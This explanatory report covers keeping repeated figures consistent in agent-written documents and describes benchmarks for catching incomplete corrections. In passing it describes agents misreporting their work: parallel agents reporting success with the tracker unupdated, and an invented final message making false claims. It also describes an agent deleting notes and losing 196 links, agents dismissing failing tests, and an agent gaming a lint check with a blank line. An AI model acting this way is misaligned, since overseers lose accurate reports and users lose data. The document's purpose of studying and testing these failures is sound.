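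A value typed by hand can still be wrong even if it is kept in only one file, so it is better to calculate it from the data where possible. Nature's *Example Quarto manuscript* (2022) demonstrates this with simulated clinical data. Its text gives 99 subjects and an average concentration of 185.36, then 159 subjects and an average of 185.28 after a second batch of data. Code in the document calculates and inserts these numbers, so the author can't mistype them or forget to update them.

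Agents can also use a program to generate tables, file lists, metadata and progress trackers. *What My Checks Missed* describes eight agents that worked in parallel, each converting one repository. All eight reported success, but none updated the shared tracking document, partly because each avoided touching the others' work. If a program had built the tracker from the eight results, no agent would have needed to edit it.

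Generating files also carries a risk, because a fault in the generator affects everything it produces. In the same article, an agent moved bookmarks from hundreds of notes into a table and deleted the notes. Its extraction program took only the first link from each note. The user compared about eight rows with the original notes and found them correct, but 196 links were missing, leaving the table with 723 rows instead of 919. Sampling rows from the table could not reveal the problem, because a missing link has no row. The user recovered the links from the project's version history.

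A generated document can also be stale, because a publishing system may reuse old results to save time. *Cache time-consuming code chunks* describes an option in the program knitr that skips a piece of code if the code hasn't changed, so a correction to the data alone may have no effect on the report. Quarto's `freeze` setting can similarly make a full rebuild rerun code only in documents whose own source has changed, or rerun none at all. After a correction, the agent should therefore force a full run and read the new output.

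### One correction in two versions of a report

Suppose a report on California's electricity gives the wrong total for January, 20,705,477 MWh. In one version of the report, an agent typed the total, or a number based on it, in six places. In the other, a data file stores the total once, and a short program rounds it, compares it with February and inserts the results into the report.

| Place | Before the correction | After the correction | What the program does |
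|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 20.7 million MWh | 20.1 million MWh | Rounds to one decimal place |
| Results paragraph | 20,705,477 MWh | 20,075,477 MWh | Inserts the total |
| Table | 20,705,477 | 20,075,477 | Inserts the total |
| Chart label | 21 million | 20 million | Rounds to the nearest million |
| Comparison with February | Down 14% | Down 12% | Calculates the change |
| Description for search engines | 20.7 million MWh | 20.1 million MWh | Rounds to one decimal place |

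To correct the typed version, the agent has to find four different forms of the number plus a percentage, edit all six places and check each one. If it gets each place right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would correct the whole report only 74% of the time.

The agent corrects the generated version by changing one value in the data file, rebuilding the report and checking the output. If the program had added up the raw records itself, nobody would have typed the total and swapped its digits. Rebuilding doesn't update copies that have already left the project, such as a PDF attached to last week's email.

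The template can't prevent an error in a sentence that interprets the figure. Suppose the summary contains this line, with an invented planning level:

```
At `{python} total_m` million MWh, January was above the planning level of 20.5 million.
```

After the correction, the report reads "At 20.1 million MWh, January was above the planning level of 20.5 million." The number is now right, but January was below the planning level, not above it. The typed version has the same problem, but the agent has to open the sentence to change the number and may notice the contradiction. In the generated version, the number changes without anyone looking at the sentence.

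A test can partly solve this by stopping the build and identifying the sentence if the total is no longer above 20.5 million. This works for any interpretation the author can write as a comparison, but "unusually high" would need to be defined first.

The template is worth the effort for a report that repeats its figures or that somebody will revise every month, but it is probably more work than it saves for a one-page memo that nobody will update.

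### Recording what each output came from

When an agent can't generate a file automatically, it can still record which inputs the file came from, so that it can mark the file as out of date when one of them changes. Build tools, which turn source code into programs, do this to avoid repeating work.

Make, one of the oldest build tools, decides what to rebuild by comparing the times at which files last changed, and it considers only the inputs that the programmer has listed. jmmv.dev (2025), a blog on build systems, gives the example of a program that depends on a setting called `LDFLAGS`. Make does not rebuild the program when this setting changes, because the setting is not a listed file.

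Newer tools compare content hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's content, and in practice any change to the content produces a different code. DVC, a tool for managing data and machine-learning projects, uses them as follows:

1. The author lists each step's command, input files and output files.
2. DVC runs the step and saves a hash of every listed input and output.
3. Before the next run, DVC checks whether the command or any input differs from the saved record.
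4. If one does, DVC treats the step as out of date and runs it again.

DVC can also track a single setting in a file, so changing one threshold doesn't rerun every step that uses the same settings file. According to its documentation, each step should rewrite its outputs completely instead of editing them, so that no old text remains.

All such records fail silently if an input is missing from the list. *Hermetic build actions*, written for developers of Google's Fuchsia operating system, warns that the build then skips the affected step and everything downstream of it. To catch these gaps, Fuchsia traces the files each step opens and reports an error for any the step did not declare.

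An agent's tool log could serve the same purpose, since every file the agent read before writing a report is a possible input. The log would also include files the agent read but didn't use, and it would omit facts the agent recalled from its context without opening a file.

Hashes work for prose as well. Doorstop is a tool for managing requirements, which are written statements of what a product must do. Its *Integrity Checks* page explains that each link between two requirements stores a hash of the parent. If somebody changes the parent, Doorstop reports the link as "suspect" until a reviewer clears it. The hash shows only that the parent changed, so fixing a typo may flag every linked requirement. A reviewer who sees many such warnings may start clearing them without reading.

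### Blocking a change until someone deals with the linked files

Agents often dismiss warnings, as the FeatureArc agents did when they called failing tests unrelated to their work. A stricter method is to reject a change until its author has updated the linked files or explained why they can stay as they are. C5-DEC CAD, a set of engineering tools that works with Doorstop, has a command that exits with an error if any item is stale, so a project can use it to block merges.

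Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, uses comments to link a passage to another file. According to *How to use Gerrit IfThisThenThat Lint to keep files in sync*, a programmer puts `LINT.IfChange` before the passage and `LINT.ThenChange`, with the name of the other file, after it. If a programmer later changes the passage but not the other file, the code-review system reports the omission. The programmer can clear the report by adding a line with a reason to the commit message.

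Fuchsia uses the same check, which also works in Markdown files, according to its *Presubmit checks*. An agent could use the check to link California's total in the data file to the paragraph that interprets it, which would catch the error that the template can't prevent. In Fuchsia the check only warns, so a team that relies on agents would have to make it block the change.

Someone has to write these links by hand in both files, because a link in only one file misses changes made only to the other. The check confirms only that the linked file changed. An agent could pass it by adding a blank line, or give a poor reason for skipping the update, so a reviewer should read the reasons. Chromium's guide says that the check should not replace testing or storing information in one place.

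### EA-Graph: tying a check to the exact content

EA-Graph, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, detects when an agent's verification notes have gone stale. It stores each verified claim with a hash of the content that the agent checked.

The hash covers a single value or piece of logic, not the whole file. In one example, a file has a table with two prices, 0.10 for "base" and 0.80 for "vip", and two functions each read one of them under another name. EA-Graph follows each name back to the table entry and hashes only that entry. When a new version of the file arrives, the system hashes the entries again and sorts the claims into three groups:

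- *unaffected*, if the content is the same
- *affected*, if the content changed and the agent can check the new version
- *unprovable*, if the content changed but the new version is unavailable

If the new file leaves out the "vip" price, the claim about that function can no longer be proved. The agent keeps the old 0.80 and marks it as no longer verified, instead of guessing a new price or deleting working code. MEMOREPAIR, by contrast, withdraws the items themselves until it has repaired them.

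Hsu and colleagues tested the idea on seven generated projects. In each, an agent maintained a TypeScript copy of a Python program with 96 functions, all previously verified. The agent then received a new version of the Python program with about 18 changed data values, one logic change and three missing definitions. It could read this version but not run it, and it had no access to the old one. It had to sort the 96 claims into the three groups. Agents had either EA-Graph's records, prose notes of what someone had checked and where, or no notes. The scores are F1 for finding the claims that were no longer safe, given as the median of the seven projects with the range in brackets.

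| Record of earlier checks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| EA-Graph | 1.00 (0.36 to 1.00) | 1.00 (1.00 in every project) |
| Prose notes | 0.27 (0 to 0.82) | 0.97 (0.72 to 1.00) |
| None | 0.29 (0 to 0.41) | 1.00 (0.69 to 1.00) |

For Haiku, the smaller model, EA-Graph helped in all seven projects, while the prose notes were no better than having none. For Sonnet, the differences were not statistically significant. Sonnet often worked out the old values by comparing the new Python program with the TypeScript copy that still matched the old version. This comparison would be harder in a project too large for the agent to read in one session.

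Tracking whole files would have caused far more false alarms. Only about 17 of the 96 functions were affected, but about 88 used something from a file that had changed, so a system that hashed files would have raised about 71 false alarms and had a precision of 19%. Agents made a similar error when an early prompt asked which functions were affected by a change in "something they depend on", answering as if any change in a file counted. After the researchers told them to judge by the specific values and logic each function used, the median score with EA-Graph rose from 0.67 to 1.00.

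Haiku sometimes did poor work even with good records. In the project where it scored 0.36, EA-Graph had listed exactly the right claims, but Haiku's own reasoning led it to reject most of them, and it reported only 22%. In another project, Haiku identified every unsafe claim but broke the TypeScript copy while trying to repair it. The copy passed 520 of 576 hidden tests before the session and none afterwards. Across the seven projects, Haiku with EA-Graph repaired a median of only 10% of what it could have repaired, compared with 85% for Sonnet.

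The experiment also gave EA-Graph easier conditions than ordinary work would. The agents received complete and correct records for all 96 functions, whereas real records may have gaps. Each combination of model, project and type of record ran only once, and the researchers did not measure the cost. The agents were correcting errors caused by a changed source, not their own mistakes.

Version control may provide much of the same benefit with less work. In 19 of 24 sessions in an early round, the agent compared the new program with the previous commit, and the type of record made no difference, so Hsu and colleagues removed the history from later rounds. An agent can use a full file history to see what changed, but it still needs a record of which checks relied on the changed values. For the California report, it could save the note "chart checked against the January total" with hashes of that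 worksheet cell and of both stored copies of the chart's value. The note would stay valid if another state's total in the same workbook were corrected, but not if the January total changed.

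## Testing an agent for unfinished corrections

To measure how often its agent leaves corrections unfinished, a team can plant an error, let the agent copy it into several places, start a correction and check every place. Three matched versions of the test show whether the agent has trouble noticing the error or fixing every copy. The procedure below combines parts of several benchmarks.

### Building the test

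Suppose the agent has to write a report on California's electricity from a workbook and a folder of raw records. The author of the test puts the wrong January total, 20,705,477 MWh, in the workbook. The raw records still add up to 20,075,477. The test then takes five steps:

1. Ask for a report that repeats the total in known places, such as a summary, a chart and a comparison with February. List these as required places. Make a separate list of protected places that the agent must leave alone, such as other states' totals.
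2. When the agent has finished the report, save a copy of all the files and search them for any other place where it used the total.
3. Send a second request, which differs between the three versions as shown below.
4. When the agent stops, save the files again and score every place on both lists.
5. Repeat the test with other errors, and run each version several times.

| Version | January total in the workbook | Second request |
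|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 20,075,477 | "Add a table of the raw records for January." |
| Told of the error | 20,705,477 | The same, plus "The January total should be 20,075,477." |
| Must find the error | 20,705,477 | "Add a table of the raw records for January." |

The second request makes the agent open the raw records in every version. The first and third versions therefore differ only in the workbook's total, and the second and third differ only in whether the agent gets the notice. The correct final files are the same in all three, so one grader can score them all. If the agent does worse when told about the error than when it has the right total from the start, it has trouble carrying out corrections. If it does worse still when it must find the error itself, it also has trouble noticing errors.

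Many runs of the third version may contain no correction, since the FeatureArc agents rarely noticed their own errors. The team should report how many runs fixed an error in at least one place, and what share of those left it in another, which is the rate of incomplete corrections.

In this example the agent copies somebody else's mistake. To get closer to self-correction, the author can alter a figure in the agent's own saved draft before the next session. *Self-Correction Bench* did something similar with single answers, placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. It measured the difference as a "blind spot":

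blind spot = 1 − (share right after the model's "own" error ÷ share right after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that did not reason before answering, though all of those models are now old.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. When the test used mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, even when the mistake was in the user's message. A test can induce real mistakes with a trap, such as a duplicated record that inflates the total. But only some runs will make the mistake, and those runs may come from weaker agents, so their scores aren't directly comparable with scores from all runs of another version.

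Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, propose a similar test for systems that store their intermediate work, though they report no results. They suggest varying the change, which could replace a rule, correct one of several similar items, affect only an unrelated part of the work, or have effects that pass through several stages. In their example, an agent has written a policy memo and then receives a new requirement that the first year be budget-neutral. The decision criteria, plan, recommendation and memo should all change, but the table of claims behind them should not. A test that graded only the memo would miss the error if the agent updated the memo but left the old plan in place.

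The test's author should also keep the grader and the answers where the agent can't read them, and set the scoring rules before running any model. Mao and colleagues did both in their benchmark of false accusations. That benchmark could also supply a fourth version of the test, to catch agents that accept every correction.

### How AGIBenchmark matches its conditions

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published precedent for the comparison between the first two versions. In November 2026, the researchers ran 15 open-weight models on 24 invented household, business and technical tasks. Each model did every task once with the final information from the start, and once with an outdated fact that an explicit notice later corrected. The required result, the tools and the grader were the same in both conditions. The researchers confirmed that a solution based on the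 outdated fact would fail every task, so an agent couldn't pass without using the correction.

In one task, the agent orders office chairs from the cheapest supplier that meets certain rules. In the corrected condition, the request is initially for 36 chairs. After the agent first looks up a quote, a notice raises the number to 44, which qualifies the order for a bulk discount from a different supplier. Seven models that had succeeded when given 44 from the start failed after the correction, and none did the reverse.

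Most of the corrections arrive this early, before the agent has done much that it would have to undo, so they mainly test whether the agent takes in new information. The three software tasks are the only ones where the correction arrives after the agent has first changed a file. In one of these, the agent is repairing a program that reads data when it learns from the notice that a blank number now means "missing" instead of zero.

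| | Succeeded after the correction | Failed after the correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with the right information from the start | 77 | 52 | 129 |
| Failed with the right information from the start | 20 | 211 | 231 |
| Total | 97 | 263 | 360 |

Across the 360 pairs of runs, 52 went from success to failure and 20 from failure to success. The net loss of 32 pairs lowered the success rate by 8.9 percentage points, from 35.8% to 26.9%. This average includes three models that completed no tasks even with the right information, so their success rates could not fall.

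The software tasks showed the opposite result, with seven gains and one loss. The notice may have made agents reread the rules, or the gains may be due to chance. The overall loss came from the tasks with early corrections, so it is not evidence that agents leave old copies behind. AGIBenchmark also has no version in which the agent must find the error, and its main score is pass or fail for the whole task.

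In 31 of the corrected runs, the agent never reached the step that triggers the notice. Zhu and colleagues still counted these runs, because dropping them would leave each model with a different set of tasks, determined by its own behavior. A team running the test above should also count runs in which the agent stops early or never copies the wrong total.

### How certain the loss is

A standard check for paired results, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs that changed. If the correction made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, so about 36 of the 72 changes should go each way. The test statistic is

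(52 − 20)² / (52 + 20) = 1,024 / 72 ≈ 14.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one as high as 14.2 about once in 6,000 times. But that calculation assumes 360 independent pairs, and the pairs in AGIBenchmark come from only 24 tasks and 15 models. If the notice in the chair task is easy to overlook, seven models may fail for the same reason, and the formula would treat their failures as seven separate pieces of evidence. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues chose not to run a significance test.

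A rough adjustment treats each model as one unit. The numerator stays the same, but the denominator becomes the sum of each model's squared net change. For example, one model lost six tasks and gained one, so it contributes 5² = 25. The squares for all 15 models add up to 124, and the statistic falls to 1,024/124 ≈ 8.3.

Treating each task as one unit lowers the statistic further. Three tasks had net losses of seven, six and six, and the software tasks had a combined net gain of six. Even if the other changes were spread as evenly as possible, the denominator would be at least 154, so the statistic would be at most about 6.6. A loss is still more likely than not, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be at 14.2. Neither adjustment accounts for shared tasks and shared models at the same time.

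Zhu and colleagues also ran each condition only once per task, so nobody can tell which of the 72 changes came from the correction and which came from the ordinary variation between runs also seen in ChainSWE. Such variation should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't readily explain the imbalance, but a second set of runs could give a noticeably different net loss. They accidentally repeated 11 runs. The three repeated on the same machine matched exactly, but all eight repeated with a different graphics driver diverged, and in five of those either the score or the delivery of the correction changed.

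Other studies found similar variation. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of task and agent setup finished in some repeated runs but not in others. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a software repair benchmark and found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement on that benchmark's 500 tasks takes about nine runs per task, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

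A test with 24 tasks is much less precise. If an agent passes half of them in a single run, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Repeated runs help show how reliable the agent is on those tasks, but they don't add tasks. The team should average each task's runs first, then compare the task averages between versions.

### Scoring every place

Four scores cover the main ways in which a correction can go wrong:

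- *required places fixed*: the share of required places that are right at the end
- *protected places changed*: the share of protected places that the agent altered
- *complete success*: 1 if every required place is right and no protected place has changed, otherwise 0
- *truth of the report*: the share of checkable claims in the agent's final message that are true

The following run is invented. The test has six required places and five protected ones.

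| Place | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the workbook | Required | Fixed |
| Chart, cached value | Required | Fixed |
| Chart, embedded workbook | Required | Still wrong |
| Summary | Required | Fixed |
| Comparison with February | Required | Still says "down 14%" |
| Note saved for later sessions | Required | Fixed |
| Texas's January total | Protected | Changed by mistake |
| Raw records, February's total, approval note, last year's report | Protected | Unchanged |

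The agent's final message reads: "I corrected the total in the workbook, the chart, the summary and the saved note. I also updated the comparison with February. Nothing else changed." Of its six claims, those about the workbook, the summary and the note are true. The other three are false, because one copy of the chart's data is still wrong, the comparison is out of date, and Texas's total has changed.

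| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Required places fixed | 4/6 | 67% |
| Protected places changed | 1/5 | 20% |
| Complete success | Two required places wrong, one protected place changed | 0 |
| Truth of the report | 3/6 | 50% |

No single score is enough to evaluate an agent. An agent that does nothing changes no protected places, and one model in AGIBenchmark had a perfect record on forbidden actions while completing none of the tasks. An agent that writes no report makes no false claims, so a missing report should score 0 for truth. AGIBenchmark also fails empty reports. The complete success score is the same for a partly successful run as for one that fixed nothing, so it should be reported with the other scores.

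Rosen and Rosen propose scoring an agent's revisions by precision and recall. In the invented run, the agent changed five places, and four of them needed a change (80% precision). Six places needed a change in total, so recall was 67%. A place counts as revised even if its new content is wrong, so the grader still has to check each value.

A team can also test whether a safeguard helps, such as giving the agent a list of dependent files, by comparing the share of required places the agent fixes with and without it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a general completion benchmark can't settle the value of safety rules if its scoring leaves out the failures those rules are meant to prevent.

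### Checking the grader

Before testing an agent, the test's author should run the grader on files whose correct verdict is already known. The grader must accept the reference answer and reject both the untouched starting files and a correct fix that comes with an unrelated change. Wu and Wu report these checks for the easy and hard tiers of OfficeEditBench, but not for the medium tier.

| Files given to the grader | Right verdict | Easy tier | Hard tier |
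|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Accept | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Untouched starting files | Reject | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct fix plus an unrelated change | Reject | 50 of 50 | Not reported as a separate set |
| Other deliberately wrong files | Reject | 2 of 2 | 12 of 12 |

Files in the easy tier with an unrelated change still averaged 90 points out of 100. In one, both requested updates were right, but the researchers had overwritten a cell on another worksheet. A team that looked only at average scores could easily miss this kind of damage. The two other wrong files in the easy tier contained text that only looked like a date, and a fixed number where a formula was required. The 12 wrong files in the hard tier included edits in the wrong place, unauthorised changes and missing files.

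A test of unfinished corrections also needs a set of files for checking the grader. For each required place, the author should take the reference answer, put the old value back in that place alone, and confirm that the grader rejects the result. With six required places, each of these files should score 5/6. If one scores 6/6, the grader isn't checking the place where the old value was put back.

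Zhu and colleagues wrote 147 wrong solutions for AGIBenchmark, each of which had to fail on a particular score. They also had an AI coding assistant write a second grader from the task descriptions. The two graders agreed on whether the agent had reached its goal in all 1,080 runs, including runs from a separate test of unclear tool replies. They disagreed on 12 judgments about forbidden actions or evidence. The second grader was based on a misreading of the task description in nine of these, and the original was too lenient in three. In one of the three, an agent's report described a cheaper quote as more expensive. The assistant had also helped to build the original graders, so the original and second graders could still share a misunderstanding.

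### How the results can mislead

**Hints in the prompt.** A few added words can change how an agent handles an error. Adding "Wait" after a model's wrong answer reduced the blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench* by 89.3%. In one task from *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code reported that an outdated instruction file conflicted with the code, but still followed the file and wrote `print`. With one sentence added to its instructions, it wrote `logging` instead. A test that asks an agent to "fix the total everywhere" would measure how well it follows that instruction, not whether it would think of the other places itself. The notice should give the right value without listing the places or the remedy. Reviewers of Mao and colleagues' benchmark rejected tasks whose prompts dictated what to do.

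The way an error is planted can also make it easy to detect. *CatchBench* (2026) inserted outdated values into records of agent runs to test programs that detect failures. Each insertion increased the distance between a value and the step that used it, so a program could score well by detecting long distances without recognising outdated values. In the California test, the wrong total should have the same format and number of digits as the right one, and the file names should not contain words such as "test" or "error".

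If the test's author forgets to list the saved note among the places that must be corrected, an agent that leaves it wrong can still get a perfect score. If the author mistakenly protects the note from changes, an agent that fixes it loses points. OfficeEditBench may contain an error like the second. One task about flight delays required cancelled flights to be listed separately, but the grader treated the row that Codex added for them as an unwanted change.

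Software benchmarks have a similar problem with incomplete tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a study in which stronger tests rejected about one in five of the leading agents' patches that earlier tests had accepted. After a few trial runs, the test's author should therefore review every change outside both lists, search for remaining copies of the old value, correct the lists, and then rescore all the runs, including those that passed.

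**A grader can reject valid answers.** In the same flight task, Codex's notes gave the right counts and percentage and said that these figures excluded four cancelled flights. The notes failed the check because the grader required one particular Chinese phrase meaning "already excluded". A grader that accepts every reference answer can still make this mistake, because the same people usually write the answers and the checks. Before the experiment, four reviewers of AGIBenchmark checked for this problem by writing other valid solutions.

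Wu and Wu have proposed, but not yet done, a review in which two people would independently judge 72 of the delivered results without knowing which product made them or what the grader decided. The sample would include both accepted and rejected files, because reviewing only the rejected ones would miss bad files that passed.

A score applies only to the model and agent program that were tested. AGIBenchmark tested 15 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, and ran them all in compressed form on desktop-class hardware, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. The software around a model can also determine its score. One small model scored zero on every task, and 60 of its 72 runs ended when it wrote a tool call in a format that the server didn't recognise. A team should test the exact setup it uses and repeat the test after every change of model or agent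 program. It should keep the tasks private so that later models can't learn the answers from their training data.
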